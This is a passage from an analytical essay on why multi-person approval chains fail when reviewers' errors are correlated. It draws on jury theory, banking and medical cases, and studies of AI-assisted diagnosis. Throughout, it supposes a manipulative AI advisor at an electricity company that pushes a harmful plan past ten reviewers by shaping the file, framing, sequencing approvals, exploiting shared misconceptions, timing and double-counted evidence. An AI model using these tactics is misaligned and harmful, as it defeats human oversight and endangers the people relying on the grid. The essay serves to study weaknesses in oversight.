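Littlewood and colleagues also mention an experiment in which two sets of programs had negatively correlated difficulties, so the helpful kind of dependence is possible. But they call the case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), interest in the approach has revived recently because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program.

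Unlike a program, a board that reads a proposal may notice things that no specification mentions. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against assuming that people who work separately will make independent mistakes. The students' mistakes were correlated even though they had no advisor trying to persuade them and no colleagues' signatures to reassure them.

A company could try to measure the combined protection directly, but confirming a very low chance of failure takes many tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. The electricity company's target is less demanding but still difficult to confirm. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, the company would need about 4,600 test cases without a failure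 to be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. It would therefore have to submit about 4,600 convincing harmful plans to its ten reviewers and see every one stopped.

Checking one strict reviewer is much easier. A person who approves a fifth of harmful plans would refuse 21 in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. If the head of grid operations refuses 21 such plans, the managers can be fairly confident that similar plans have at most a 20 per cent chance of passing, even without knowing how the other nine reviewers decide.

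## Reviewers who share a file, a framing or each other's verdicts

The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still wrote programs that failed on the same cases. Reviewers in an organisation are rarely that independent. At the electricity company, all ten read the same proposal, so they all see the reorganisation framed the same way. They also share the firm's beliefs about how its equipment works, and each can usually see who has already signed. Any of these links can lead several reviewers to approve the same harmful plan, and all of them existed in organisations long before AI.

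### One file for every juror

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries. It shows that the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows, if two conditions hold. The first is that each juror has the same better-than-even chance of reaching the right verdict. The second is that, if we already know whether the defendant is guilty, knowing one juror's vote doesn't help us predict another's.

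Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's assumption would make it impossible for evidence to mislead a large enough jury. However, the wind might blow an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the hair might convince every juror of that person's guilt. The assumption could suit jurors who each viewed the scene from a different spot and found a separate piece of evidence. But real jurors hear the same evidence in court, and most legal systems forbid them to use any other.

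A shared file breaks independence because misleading evidence in it can lead every reviewer to the same error. If we know that a defendant is guilty and the first ten jurors vote to acquit, the evidence they all saw is probably misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption of independence, the ten wrong votes would not help us predict the eleventh.

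Dietrich and List therefore assume that the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence. For any body of evidence there is an ideal verdict, the one that the best possible reader would reach from it without knowing the truth. Each juror has a better-than-even chance of reaching the ideal verdict, and jurors misread the evidence independently. As the jury grows, the majority almost certainly reaches the ideal verdict. Its chance of reaching the *correct* verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and adding more jurors cannot raise it any further.

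An approval chain needs everyone's consent instead of a majority, but it is easy to adapt the model. Suppose that the file on a harmful plan is reassuring with probability *m*, meaning that even an ideal reader would approve, and that each reviewer agrees with the ideal reader with probability *c*. The plan can then collect ten approvals if ten people correctly read a reassuring file, or if all ten misread an alarming one. So

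P(all ten approve) = *m* × *c*¹⁰ + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *c*)¹⁰.

If *m* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.9, a single reviewer approves 18 per cent of harmful plans. Ten independent reviewers with that same approval rate would all approve about one harmful plan in 28 million. Ten reviewers who share a file would all approve about one in 29, nearly a million times as many. Almost all the harmful plans that pass have reassuring files, because ten reviewers hardly ever all misread an alarming one.

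An eleventh reviewer would still refuse a tenth of these plans, but only because she misread a file that should have persuaded her, and she would refuse a tenth of the sound plans for the same reason. She makes every plan less likely to pass without making an approved plan any safer. If sound plans have misleadingly alarming files as often as harmful plans have misleadingly reassuring ones, a full set of approvals multiplies the odds that a plan is safe by nine, and extra reviewers can't increase that number. So if one reorganisation in 100 is harmful, about one approved reorganisation in 900 will be harmful.

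Dietrich and List draw a similar conclusion about criminal trials. If a court must be 95 per cent sure before it convicts, and evidence that points to guilt is right only 90 per cent of the time, even a unanimous jury of ten million can't justify a conviction.

Their model is close to the one in which plans vary in appeal, with the appeal coming from the file. But the hair at the crime scene is misleading by bad luck, whereas an advisor that writes the file has some control over *m*. If half of its files on harmful plans are reassuring, ten reviewers will approve 17 per cent of those plans.

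Unlike jurors, the company's reviewers can look beyond the file. The head of grid operations can phone a substation and ask how long it would take to restart it by hand. Her decision then rests partly on evidence that the advisor didn't write. But she needs time and a reason to make the call. Judges in Utah spent a median of three minutes on each warrant application, which leaves little time for such checks.

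### The same facts in different words

Even an accurate file can push all its readers the same way. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose the first. Another group chose between the same two programmes, described by deaths instead of lives saved. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first.

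Suppose a government will adopt the certain programme only if ten reviewers all choose it. Averaged over the two wordings, each reviewer chooses it 47 per cent of the time, so the product rule gives a chance of about 0.0005 that all ten will. But if a coin toss decides which wording all ten receive, the chance is about 0.019, or 36 times as high, even though the reviewers never confer and neither version of the file contains anything false.

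An advisor trying to get the certain programme approved would describe the options in terms of lives saved rather than choose the framing by coin toss. This raises every reviewer's approval probability to 0.72 and the chance of ten approvals to about 0.037.

The effect has been replicated, but it seems to be smaller than first reported. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants and found an effect roughly half the original size. At that size, perhaps 63 per cent of people would choose the certain programme under one wording and 37 per cent under the other. Ten reviewers given the same randomly chosen wording would then all choose the certain programme about 0.5 per cent of the time, five times as often as the product rule implies. Halving the effect removes most of the increase, but a factor of five is still a large error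 in a safety calculation.

Researchers disagree about what causes the framing effect. David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that the effect vanished when he made the numbers exact. Others have still found the effect with exact numbers. If Mandel is right, Tversky and Kahneman's participants were reading an ambiguous sentence fairly sensibly, but ten reviewers would still tend to read it the same way. Professional training may not help much. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that lung cancer surgery appealed more to both doctors and patients when its results were described as chances of survival instead of chances of death.

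None of these people had to spot a harmful plan. The two disease programmes save the same number of lives on average, so little besides the wording could sway their choice. A grid engineer who has seen that the reorganisation would leave the region without power is unlikely to change her mind because the proposal describes "one modern control room" instead of two closures. The framing probably matters more before she has seen the danger. A proposal titled "Savings in network operations" draws every department's attention to the savings, and ten people can check those carefully without anyone asking how the network would restart.

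### Three approvals at Citibank

In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders to Revlon, the cosmetics firm, but sent them nearly $900 million. Citibank required three people to approve such a payment, and all three approved this one. Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 decision on whether the lenders could keep the money describes what happened.

Citibank's job was to pass Revlon's payments on to its lenders. Revlon wanted to pay the interest it owed to some lenders who were leaving the loan. Citibank's software had no simple way to do this, so staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then direct the principal (the borrowed sum) to an internal account so that it never left the bank. To do this, they had to enter the internal account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal".

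An employee of a contractor in India filled in only the field labelled "principal". A colleague there checked the entry and passed it. A Citibank manager in Delaware then gave the final approval, noting that the principal was going to the internal account. All three wrongly believed that one field was enough, although the bank's manual listed all the fields they needed to fill in. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but some money was supposed to leave, and the warning did not include the amount. Staff discovered the mistake the next day.

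More care of the usual kind would not have helped, because each person checked the entry against the same wrong idea of what it should look like. If three reviewers each independently catch nine typing slips in ten, only one slip in 1,000 gets past them all. But suppose one wrong entry in 50 comes from a belief that all three share, so none of them catches it, and the rest are typing slips. About 2.1 per cent of all wrong entries then get through, 21 times as many as before. The shared belief accounts for 95 per cent of these, and adding a fourth reviewer who holds it would reduce the 2.1 per cent only to 2.0.

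The same sum is a reason not to read too much into the Citibank case. The bank's rule had presumably stopped many ordinary slips that never reached a court, and people heard about this one because all three checks failed. The case can't show how often three approvals fail, but it fits the expectation that errors which survive several checks will mostly be ones the checkers shared.

Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*, but others refused to return more than $500 million. Furman ruled in their favour, and an appeal court overturned his decision in September 2022. Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) quotes the appeal judges as saying that the repayment was so unexpected that the lenders should have suspected a mistake.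 Citibank also knew that the loan was not yet due, and an employee who compared the total leaving the bank with the interest owed could have caught the error without understanding the three fields.

Citibank's mistake was an accident, but an advisor that had read a company's manuals and emails could look for a similar shared belief and build a plan on it. For example, all ten reviewers at the electricity company might wrongly believe that the new software can restart the network without crews at the substations. A plan that relied on this belief could pass even a very thorough review by all ten. Someone who knew better, such as a retired operator or the software's supplier, could still notice the error, so the advisor would also need to know who might see the plan.

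### A second nurse at the bedside

The Citibank manager knew that two colleagues had already approved the entry. Some hospitals try to keep that kind of knowledge out of their medicine checks. In an independent double check, two nurses separately verify details such as the drug and dose without telling each other what they expect to find. In a primed check, one nurse gives the other part of the answer, such as the drug's name, and the other confirms it.

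At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose, and a reviewer who did not know how the doses had been checked compared them with the patients' records. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and explained how to do one. The nurses checked 36 of these doses independently and primed the second nurse for 3,296, or 92.5 per cent. For the rest, they left the check incomplete or skipped it.

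The required checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one, counting even small departures from procedure. The comparison was imprecise. Allowing for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error with a check could have been anywhere from a third lower to a fifth higher than without one. Only 36 checks were independent, far too few to show whether independence would have helped.

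Where policy left the decision to the nurses, they chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 doses. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without. This suggests that a second opinion may be more useful when someone asks for it, perhaps because the nurse has a particular doubt that a colleague can resolve.

The hospital's managers would have concluded from a list of signatures that nurses followed the policy more than nine times in ten. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a documented check was not necessarily independent. Likewise, ten signatures on a page at the electricity company do not necessarily represent ten independent checks.

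Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and rated only three as good. In one, which covered 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were less than half as high with a double check. Another, a small simulation, found no statistically significant effect on dose errors. The third measured only whether nurses did the checks.

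A much larger trial, of 129,234 doses on wards for elderly patients, found 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 3.0 with single checks. If the second nurse had independently caught half of the first nurse's mistakes, the rate would have fallen by half, but it was only 29 per cent lower. The trial relied on voluntary reports for some kinds of error, so it probably missed many errors, and the true reduction could be larger or smaller.

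Correlation also affected research on double checking. In a trial with 5,238 insulin injections, double checking seemed to clearly reduce errors, but the reduction was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections. One nurse's errors tend to resemble each other, so the injections provided much less information than the same number of independent ones would have.

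In all these studies, both nurses checked the same thing. The errors were honest mistakes, except in the simulation, where the researchers planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose. The studies are therefore poor evidence about how engineering and finance, which look for different faults, would review a dangerous plan. They are more relevant to a department that signs after reading another department's summary, because that is a primed check, and the Sydney figures give little reason to count a primed check as a second opinion.

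### Earlier signatures as evidence

A reviewer can have good reason to follow her colleagues, because their approvals are evidence that a plan is sound. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that sensible people who reason this way can leave most of what they know unused. They called this an informational cascade.

Suppose harmful and sound plans are equally common, and each reviewer's private impression of a plan is right two times in three. The reviewers decide in turn, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. A reviewer approves a plan if it seems more likely to be sound than harmful.

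Engineering goes first and follows its own impression. Legal goes next and sees that engineering has approved. If legal's own impression is favourable, it approves too. If not, the two impressions cancel out, and we assume legal follows its own and refuses. If finance sees two approvals, it can infer that both impressions were favourable. It then approves even if its own impression is unfavourable, because the evidence is still two to one in the plan's favour. Finance's approval therefore adds no information, so everyone after it is in the same position.

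A harmful plan makes a favourable impression on a reviewer one time in three, so it gets past both engineering and legal one time in nine. The other eight reviewers then approve it too. If all ten followed their own impressions, it would pass about once in 59,000 tries. The company's ten sign-offs are therefore only as effective as two independent ones. When a harmful plan passes, an average of more than five of the last eight reviewers have approved a plan that they would have refused if they had reviewed it alone.

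Cascades start easily in an approval chain. One refusal stops the plan, so every later reviewer sees only approvals. An advisor or an enthusiastic manager can encourage a cascade by taking the plan to the most sympathetic departments first, which is how Bowen's bandwagon works.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in the laboratory in 1997. They chose one of two urns at random. Two thirds of the balls in one urn had one marking, and two thirds in the other had a different marking. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private and guessing aloud which urn it came from. Correct guesses earned cash. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they were possible, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

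Later experiments suggest that people follow others less than the theory predicts. In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker combined the data from 13 of them and found that, on average, participants went against their own information only when the odds that it was misleading were better than two to one, although anything above even odds should have been enough. In the example above, a finance department with an unfavourable impression faces odds of exactly two to one. A typical participant in its position might refuse, which would end the cascade.

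Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. Suppose the head of grid operations comes last and her impression is right nine times in ten. Her nine-to-one evidence against a harmful plan outweighs the four-to-one evidence from engineering and legal, so she refuses, and the plan's chance of passing falls from 11 per cent to about 1 per cent. But trusting her own judgement over nine signatures may be harder in a boardroom than with a ball from an urn.

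### A fingerprint from Madrid

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A computer search of the FBI's database produced 20 candidates, one of whom was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was his. A second examiner verified the match, and a supervisor agreed.

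In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison had been negative. The FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed independent expert also declared a match. That same day, after Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, news came that the Spanish police had identified the print as that of an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

A 2006 report by the US Justice Department's Inspector General found that the error began because the two men's prints were unusually similar. It also found that examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print and started to see some of its details in the blurred one from Madrid. Under the FBI's procedure at the time, the verifier knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The court's expert knew it too. So only one of the four experts who agreed had examined the prints without knowing someone else's answer.

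Each expert examined the prints, so this was not a pure cascade, but knowing the earlier verdict seems to have affected what they saw. An experiment by Itiel Dror and colleagues, also from 2006, supports this. They gave five experienced examiners pairs of prints that each had judged a match years before, and told them the prints were from the Mayfield error. Only one of the five still called them a match. The sample was small, but the result suggests that an expected answer can push an expert towards refusing as well as approving.

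The FBI's computer search picked the closest candidates from tens of millions of people, so it was likely to find an innocent person whose print would look convincing to the verifiers, even though nobody meant to fool them. An advisor that searches many plans for one that reviewers will accept creates the same problem. Because the prints were so alike, an examiner who knew nothing of the earlier verdicts might also have declared a match, so the case can't show how much a blind check would have helped.

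The Spanish police made their own comparison and got it right. They had no veto, so the FBI could carry on despite their doubts. If the arrest had needed their approval, it would not have gone ahead, even with four experts in favour.

### Leaving it to the others

People may also check less carefully because they know that others are checking. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued in 2004 that adding guards to nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, partly for this reason. He also warned that any extra guard might be working with the thieves. That danger applies less to an approval chain, because a corrupt reviewer can't sign for the other nine, whereas a corrupt guard may be able to open a gate alone. Less careful checking is a more general problem, and a recent trial with nurses measured it.

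*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) describes 41 simulations, each with two nurses from children's hospitals. The pairs prepared and gave medicines under both single checks and independent double checks, and the researchers planted errors. The table compares the results with those expected from two equally good nurses who miss errors independently. Its last column gives the number of independent single checks that would have found as many errors as the double check did.

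| Nurses | Errors found, single check | Errors found, double check | Double check if independence held | Effective number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 1.4 |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% | 0.8 |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 1.7 |

Adding a second nurse therefore helped less than half as much as the product rule implies, even though the researchers had asked for independent checks. Among less experienced nurses, the second check seems to have added nothing, though the drop from 73 to 67 per cent could be chance. More experienced nurses came fairly close to independence.

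Some of the shortfall must come from errors that are hard for anyone to see. But the less experienced nurses found 26 per cent more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Copying can't explain the difference, because the first checker has no earlier verdict to copy. Most likely, they relied on the second checker. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* reports that the drop across all the nurses was 10 per cent, and that researchers have found the same tendency among groups from aviation to rescue work.

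A reviewer may also find an error and let it pass. Pfeiffer (2020), in an editorial on the review of double-checking studies, notes that checkers may not dare to correct someone senior. Observers saw this happen in the simulation that Koyama and colleagues reviewed. At the electricity company, a procurement officer who has doubts about the software contract may say nothing if the chief executive has already signed it.

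Reduced effort can let many more harmful plans through a long chain. If each of ten reviewers would refuse half of all harmful plans when working alone, but only a quarter when nine others are also checking, the chance that a harmful plan passes rises from 0.1 per cent to 5.6 per cent. This assumes that they still decide independently. The chain is still much safer than one careful reviewer, who lets half of the harmful plans through. Ten reviewers do worse than that one only if each refuses fewer than about one harmful plan in 15.

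The nurses' effort fell much less than that. But they were looking for errors over a couple of hours in a simulation, and reviewers who sign routine files all year may be less attentive. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands once they had answered 50 or more requests, and they had no colleagues to rely on.

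## Reviewers who all hear the same AI

A company that gives its staff an AI system usually gives everyone the same one. At the electricity company, engineering might ask it whether the network can restart without crews, finance might ask it to check the savings, and the board might ask it for a summary. The AI is then a shared recommender, meaning that its advice reaches several or all of the reviewers. That advice could lead them all to the same wrong decision, even if they never meet and read different files. How much this weakens the approval chain depends on how often they follow the advice and whether they tend to follow it on the same occasions.

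### Following an opinion leader

Boland, Proschan and Tong modeled this situation in 1989 by adding an opinion leader to Condorcet's jury. The leader has no vote but forms a view of the case, and each juror either follows that view or judges alone. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, works out how strongly this connects the votes.

Call the probability that a reviewer follows the leader the deference rate, *d*. Suppose that the leader would approve a harmful plan with probability *p*, that each reviewer judging alone would do so with the same probability, and that all these judgements are independent. If the leader approves, a reviewer approves with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*, because she either follows the leader or approves on her own judgement. If the leader refuses, she approves with probability (1 − *d*)*p*. Averaging over the two cases gives

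*p* × [*d* + (1 − *d*)*p*] + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*)*p* = *p*.

Each reviewer therefore approves exactly as often as she would without a leader, so her approval rate gives no hint that she is following anyone. The effect appears only when we look at two reviewers together. Once we know the leader's view, they decide independently, so we can square each reviewer's probability:

P(both approve) = *p* × [*d* + (1 − *d*)*p*]² + (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *d*)*p*]² = *p*² + *d*² × *p*(1 − *p*).

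If the reviewers were independent, the answer would be *p*² alone. The extra term is the covariance of their decisions. Dividing it by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of one yes-or-no decision, gives

correlation = *d*².

The correlation between two reviewers is the square of *d* because the leader connects them only when both follow, which happens with probability *d* × *d*. If each follows three times in ten, the correlation is only 0.09, but ten reviewers who each approve half of all harmful plans would still all approve about 0.7 per cent of them, seven times as many as the product rule implies.

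With a deference rate of 0.45, the correlation is about 0.2 and about 2 per cent of harmful plans get through, as in the earlier example with two kinds of plan. Here a plan's appeal is about 0.72 if the leader likes it and 0.28 if not.

An approval chain protects against a mistaken leader better than a majority vote does. If voters are right 65 per cent of the time when they judge alone, Karge's condition implies that a large group can reliably outvote the leader only if they defer less than about 23 per cent of the time. In a chain, one refusal is enough to block a plan. Suppose each reviewer defers nine times in ten and otherwise approves half of all harmful plans. Each would refuse only 5 per cent of the harmful plans that the leader supports, but a chain of ten such reviewers would block about 40 per cent of them.

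### An advisor that recommends its own plan

The opinion leader sometimes refuses. An AI advisor that wrote the reorganisation will presumably recommend it to everyone, so the calculation changes.

A recommendation that never varies can't make the reviewers' decisions rise and fall together. If each reviewer decides separately whether to follow it, her approval probability goes up to *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*, but the decisions remain independent and the product rule still holds:

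P(all approve) = [*d* + (1 − *d*)*p*]ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.3, each reviewer approves with probability 0.65, and the plan passes ten sign-offs with probability 0.013. That is about 14 times the original one in 1,024, but the plan still nearly always fails.

Now suppose that trust in the advisor is common, so that on any given plan either all ten reviewers defer or none of them does. The plan then passes whenever they defer, and otherwise has to get past ten independent judgements:

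P(all approve) = *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*ⁿ.

With the same numbers this is 0.30. The table shows how far apart the two results are at other deference rates.

| Deference rate | Each reviewer's approval probability | Chance of passing all ten, separate deference | Chance of passing all ten, common deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.3% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.6% | 50% |
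| 0.7 | 0.85 | 20% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 60% | 90% |

Each reviewer approves equally often in both cases, so a manager could tell the cases apart only by checking whether the reviewers follow the advisor on the same plans. The difference also affects how much adding reviewers helps. With separate deference at a rate of 0.3, an eleventh reviewer would still stop 35 per cent of the harmful plans that reach her. With common deference she would stop almost none, and the chance of a harmful plan passing can never fall below 30 per cent.

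In most companies, reviewers' trust in the advisor probably rises and falls together to some degree. They may attend the same training course, hear about the same embarrassing mistake, or be told by the chief executive to use the system more. A very persuasive proposal could also win over all ten reviewers at once. But each reviewer has her own experience of the advisor, and an engineer can check its claims about substations much more easily than its claims about employment law.

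Even partly shared trust can make approval much more likely. Suppose the deference rate is 0.6 in half of all months, after the advisor has done something impressive, and zero in the rest. Within any month, reviewers decide separately. The average rate is still 0.3, but the reorganisation passes 5 per cent of the time, four times as often as with a steady rate of 0.3. An advisor that waited for a high-deference month would win approval 11 per cent of the time.

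### Doctors who share one AI

Some of the best evidence on people who receive the same advice comes from medicine, where researchers can compare each reader's answer with a reference diagnosis.

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) asked 13 American physicians to read 750 still images twice, at least 28 days apart, once alone and once with an AI that flags eight kinds of abnormal finding. With the AI, the physicians caught 88.5 per cent of the abnormal findings instead of 54.2 per cent, and raised fewer false alarms. Their agreement with one another rose from 0.26 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

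People who become more accurate agree more often even if their remaining mistakes are unrelated, so this rise in agreement does not show that the physicians came to share more errors. Two people who each independently catch 54 per cent of abnormalities will agree on about half of the abnormal images. If each catches 88.5 per cent, they will agree on about 80 per cent.

The AI's diagnosis differed from the reference diagnosis in about 12 per cent of cases, and these errors are more informative. When the AI missed an abnormal finding, the physicians followed it in 70 per cent of cases, and when it raised a false alarm, they followed it in 76 per cent.

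Some reviewers would have made the same mistake without the AI, so these percentages overstate deference. Reviewers working alone missed 46 per cent of abnormal findings, so in the model a deference rate of 0.45 is enough to produce the 70 per cent (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.46 = 0.70). They also raised false alarms about 19 per cent of the time, and the same calculation gives a deference rate of 0.70 for those. Both estimates may still be too high, because images that mislead an AI may also be harder than average for people.

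These averages don't show whether the physicians followed the AI on the same images. If ten physicians each accepted 76 per cent of its false alarms independently, all ten would accept only 6 per cent. If they all accepted the same ones, the figure would be 76 per cent. The actual figure is probably somewhere in between, since some kinds of mistake were much easier to reject than others. The physicians often overruled false alarms about organs on the wrong side of the body, but less often those about the position of the great vessels, the large arteries that leave the heart.

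This study is one of the closer parallels to an approval chain, because qualified professionals worked separately with the same AI. But nobody's treatment depended on their answers, and no rule required all of them to agree. Some of the researchers also work for the company that sells the AI.

Even an AI that is less accurate than its users can make their judgments more alike. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists looked for fractures in 336 X-ray images of children with brittle bones. The AI alone was right on 75 per cent of examinations, and the average radiologist on 83 per cent. With the AI's help, the radiologists reached 91 per cent, and their agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.74. When they changed their reading of an image, they moved towards the AI's reading about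 three times in four, and these changes were usually correct.

However, the average number of individual fractures the radiologists missed rose slightly with the AI's help, from 41 to 47 out of 206. The AI itself missed 80. In one image with three fractures, it marked none, and some radiologists then withdrew fractures they had correctly found the first time. In another, it marked a fracture that did not exist, and none of the seven radiologists accepted it. All of them read the images without the AI first, so practice may explain some of the changes.

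The contrast between those two images matters for the electricity company because its advisor's proposal would be more likely to leave out any mention of restarting the network by hand than to contain an obvious false statement that ten people could reject. If reviewers take the omission to mean there is no problem, they may all drop the same correct objection.

Other studies found weaker effects. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, agreement among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61 with AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, three groups of readers in Singapore agreed slightly more with AI, but each increase could have been due to chance. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found no increase among six radiologists, whose agreement was 0.58 without AI and 0.57 with it.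 Each radiologist gave almost the same readings with and without AI, so there was little deference for them to share.

There is also some direct evidence that reviewers can defer to an AI on different mistakes. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), 29 participants examined cells with help from an AI. Individuals often accepted its false alarms, but more than half of them rarely accepted the same one. A majority vote would have removed most of these mistakes, and requiring everyone's consent would have removed still more. But an advisor that chose its plans for their appeal would look for the rare mistakes that most people accept.

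### When advice makes errors less alike

A shared AI can also make people's mistakes more varied. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tool and tutor?* with 336 medical trainees new to radiology. After a lecture and a short workshop, each trainee took a test that involved classifying 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to have an AI's help during the workshop, the test, both or neither. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

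To see how alike the trainees' errors were, the researchers grouped them into hypothetical committees of three that decided by majority vote. They compared the committees' accuracy with that expected of three equally able people whose errors were independent. The last column of the table shows the difference, which is how much accuracy the committees lost to shared errors.

| When trainees had AI | One trainee | Committee if errors were independent | Actual committee | Gap |
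|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 75.6% | 70.5% | 5.1 points |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 79.7% | 73.3% | 6.4 points |
| Test only | 75.5% | 84.9% | 82.6% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 90.8% | 88.8% | 2.0 points |

AI help during the test cut the gap by more than half. Many unaided trainees probably shared misconceptions, as the students in Knight and Leveson's software experiment did, and the AI corrected some of them. The remaining mistakes differed more from one trainee to another. AI help only in the workshop slightly increased the gap, perhaps because it gave the trainees a similar way of reading scans.

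A second experiment, with 240 other trainees, suggests that the benefit can last. Some trainees read 15 scans with the AI and then 15 more without it. Their gap on the later scans was 2.6 points, compared with 5.2 for trainees who never had the AI's help.

Trainees in the group that had the AI only during the test rejected its classification 67 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 23 per cent of the time when it was right. The physicians who read ultrasound images rejected less than a third of their AI's mistakes. The researchers gave the trainees some reasons to be careful by telling them that the AI could be wrong and paying a prize to the top performers. The physicians were much more experienced, so expertise alone doesn't seem to prevent deference.

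We can't simply apply these results to an approval chain, because the gap is an average over all 30 scans, and the AI was right about 25 of them. A harmful plan that an advisor recommends is more like one of the five scans the AI got wrong. The AI's help could remove shared mistakes on the 25 scans, add some on the other five, and still reduce the average. The high rate of rejection is reassuring, because if ten reviewers each independently followed a bad recommendation a third of the time, all ten would follow it about once in 60,000 tries. But five scans are a small sample of an AI's possible mistakes.

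### Counting the same evidence twice

Reviewers who always use their own judgement can still go wrong together if they misjudge how much the AI's advice adds to what they know. Suppose the head of engineering first thinks the reorganisation is three times as likely to be harmful as safe. She then reads a supplier's test report that doubles the odds that it is safe. The odds are now three to two that it is harmful, so she should refuse it.

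The advisor has read the same report and recommends the plan because of it. If the reviewer treats this as a second piece of evidence and doubles the odds again, they become four to three in favour, and she approves. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. All ten reviewers could make it at once, since they can all read the report and hear the recommendation.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that people who neglect the overlap can make worse decisions with an AI than without one. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse by receiving more of it, because she could ignore anything that added nothing. The paper also cites an experiment in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances, and theoretical work by Levy and colleagues showing that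 a persuader can exploit correlation neglect to manipulate beliefs. An advisor could do this by presenting the same test report in a technical summary, a financial forecast and a risk assessment, as if each were independent support.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, also considers how much weight people give the AI. In its model, a person who ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's, and gives the AI's evidence full weight, can become less accurate as the AI improves. This can happen if she already has more than half of the AI's evidence, because a better AI mostly gives her more evidence to count twice. Giving the AI too little weight can protect her from this.

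Kong and colleagues then applied the model to 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two AI models. The workers were 21 percentage points more accurate with AI, but they gave its information only about a quarter of the weight that a perfectly rational person would. At that weight, a better AI would reduce accuracy only if about 86 per cent of its evidence were already familiar to the workers. We can learn little from the data about whether the workers counted evidence twice, because their knowledge overlapped only slightly with the AI's. The overlap could be much greater in an approval chain, since the reviewers and the advisor often work from the same file.

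Reviewers can also mistake their colleagues' approvals for independent evidence. Suppose an AI advisor's recommendation doubles the odds that a plan is safe, and three departments approve the plan only because the advisor recommended it. A board that treated the recommendation and the three approvals as four independent, equally strong opinions would multiply the odds by 16, when it should only double them.

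### Checking the advisor with another AI

A reviewer who doubts the advisor but has no time to investigate might ask another AI to check the proposal. Whether this helps depends partly on how different the second system's mistakes are from the advisor's.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied this using decisions much like sign-offs. They had 28 language models approve or reject a large set of items, such as factual claims, maths solutions and computer programs, some of which contained planted errors. The models cast 174,384 votes. Li and Hai assume that a model forms a hidden score for each item and approves it if the score passes a cutoff. They estimate the correlation between models' scores separately for good and bad items.

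Repeated runs of the same model had a typical correlation of 1.00, so a second run made practically the same mistakes as the first. A majority vote among three runs was barely better than a single run. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.60 on bad items.

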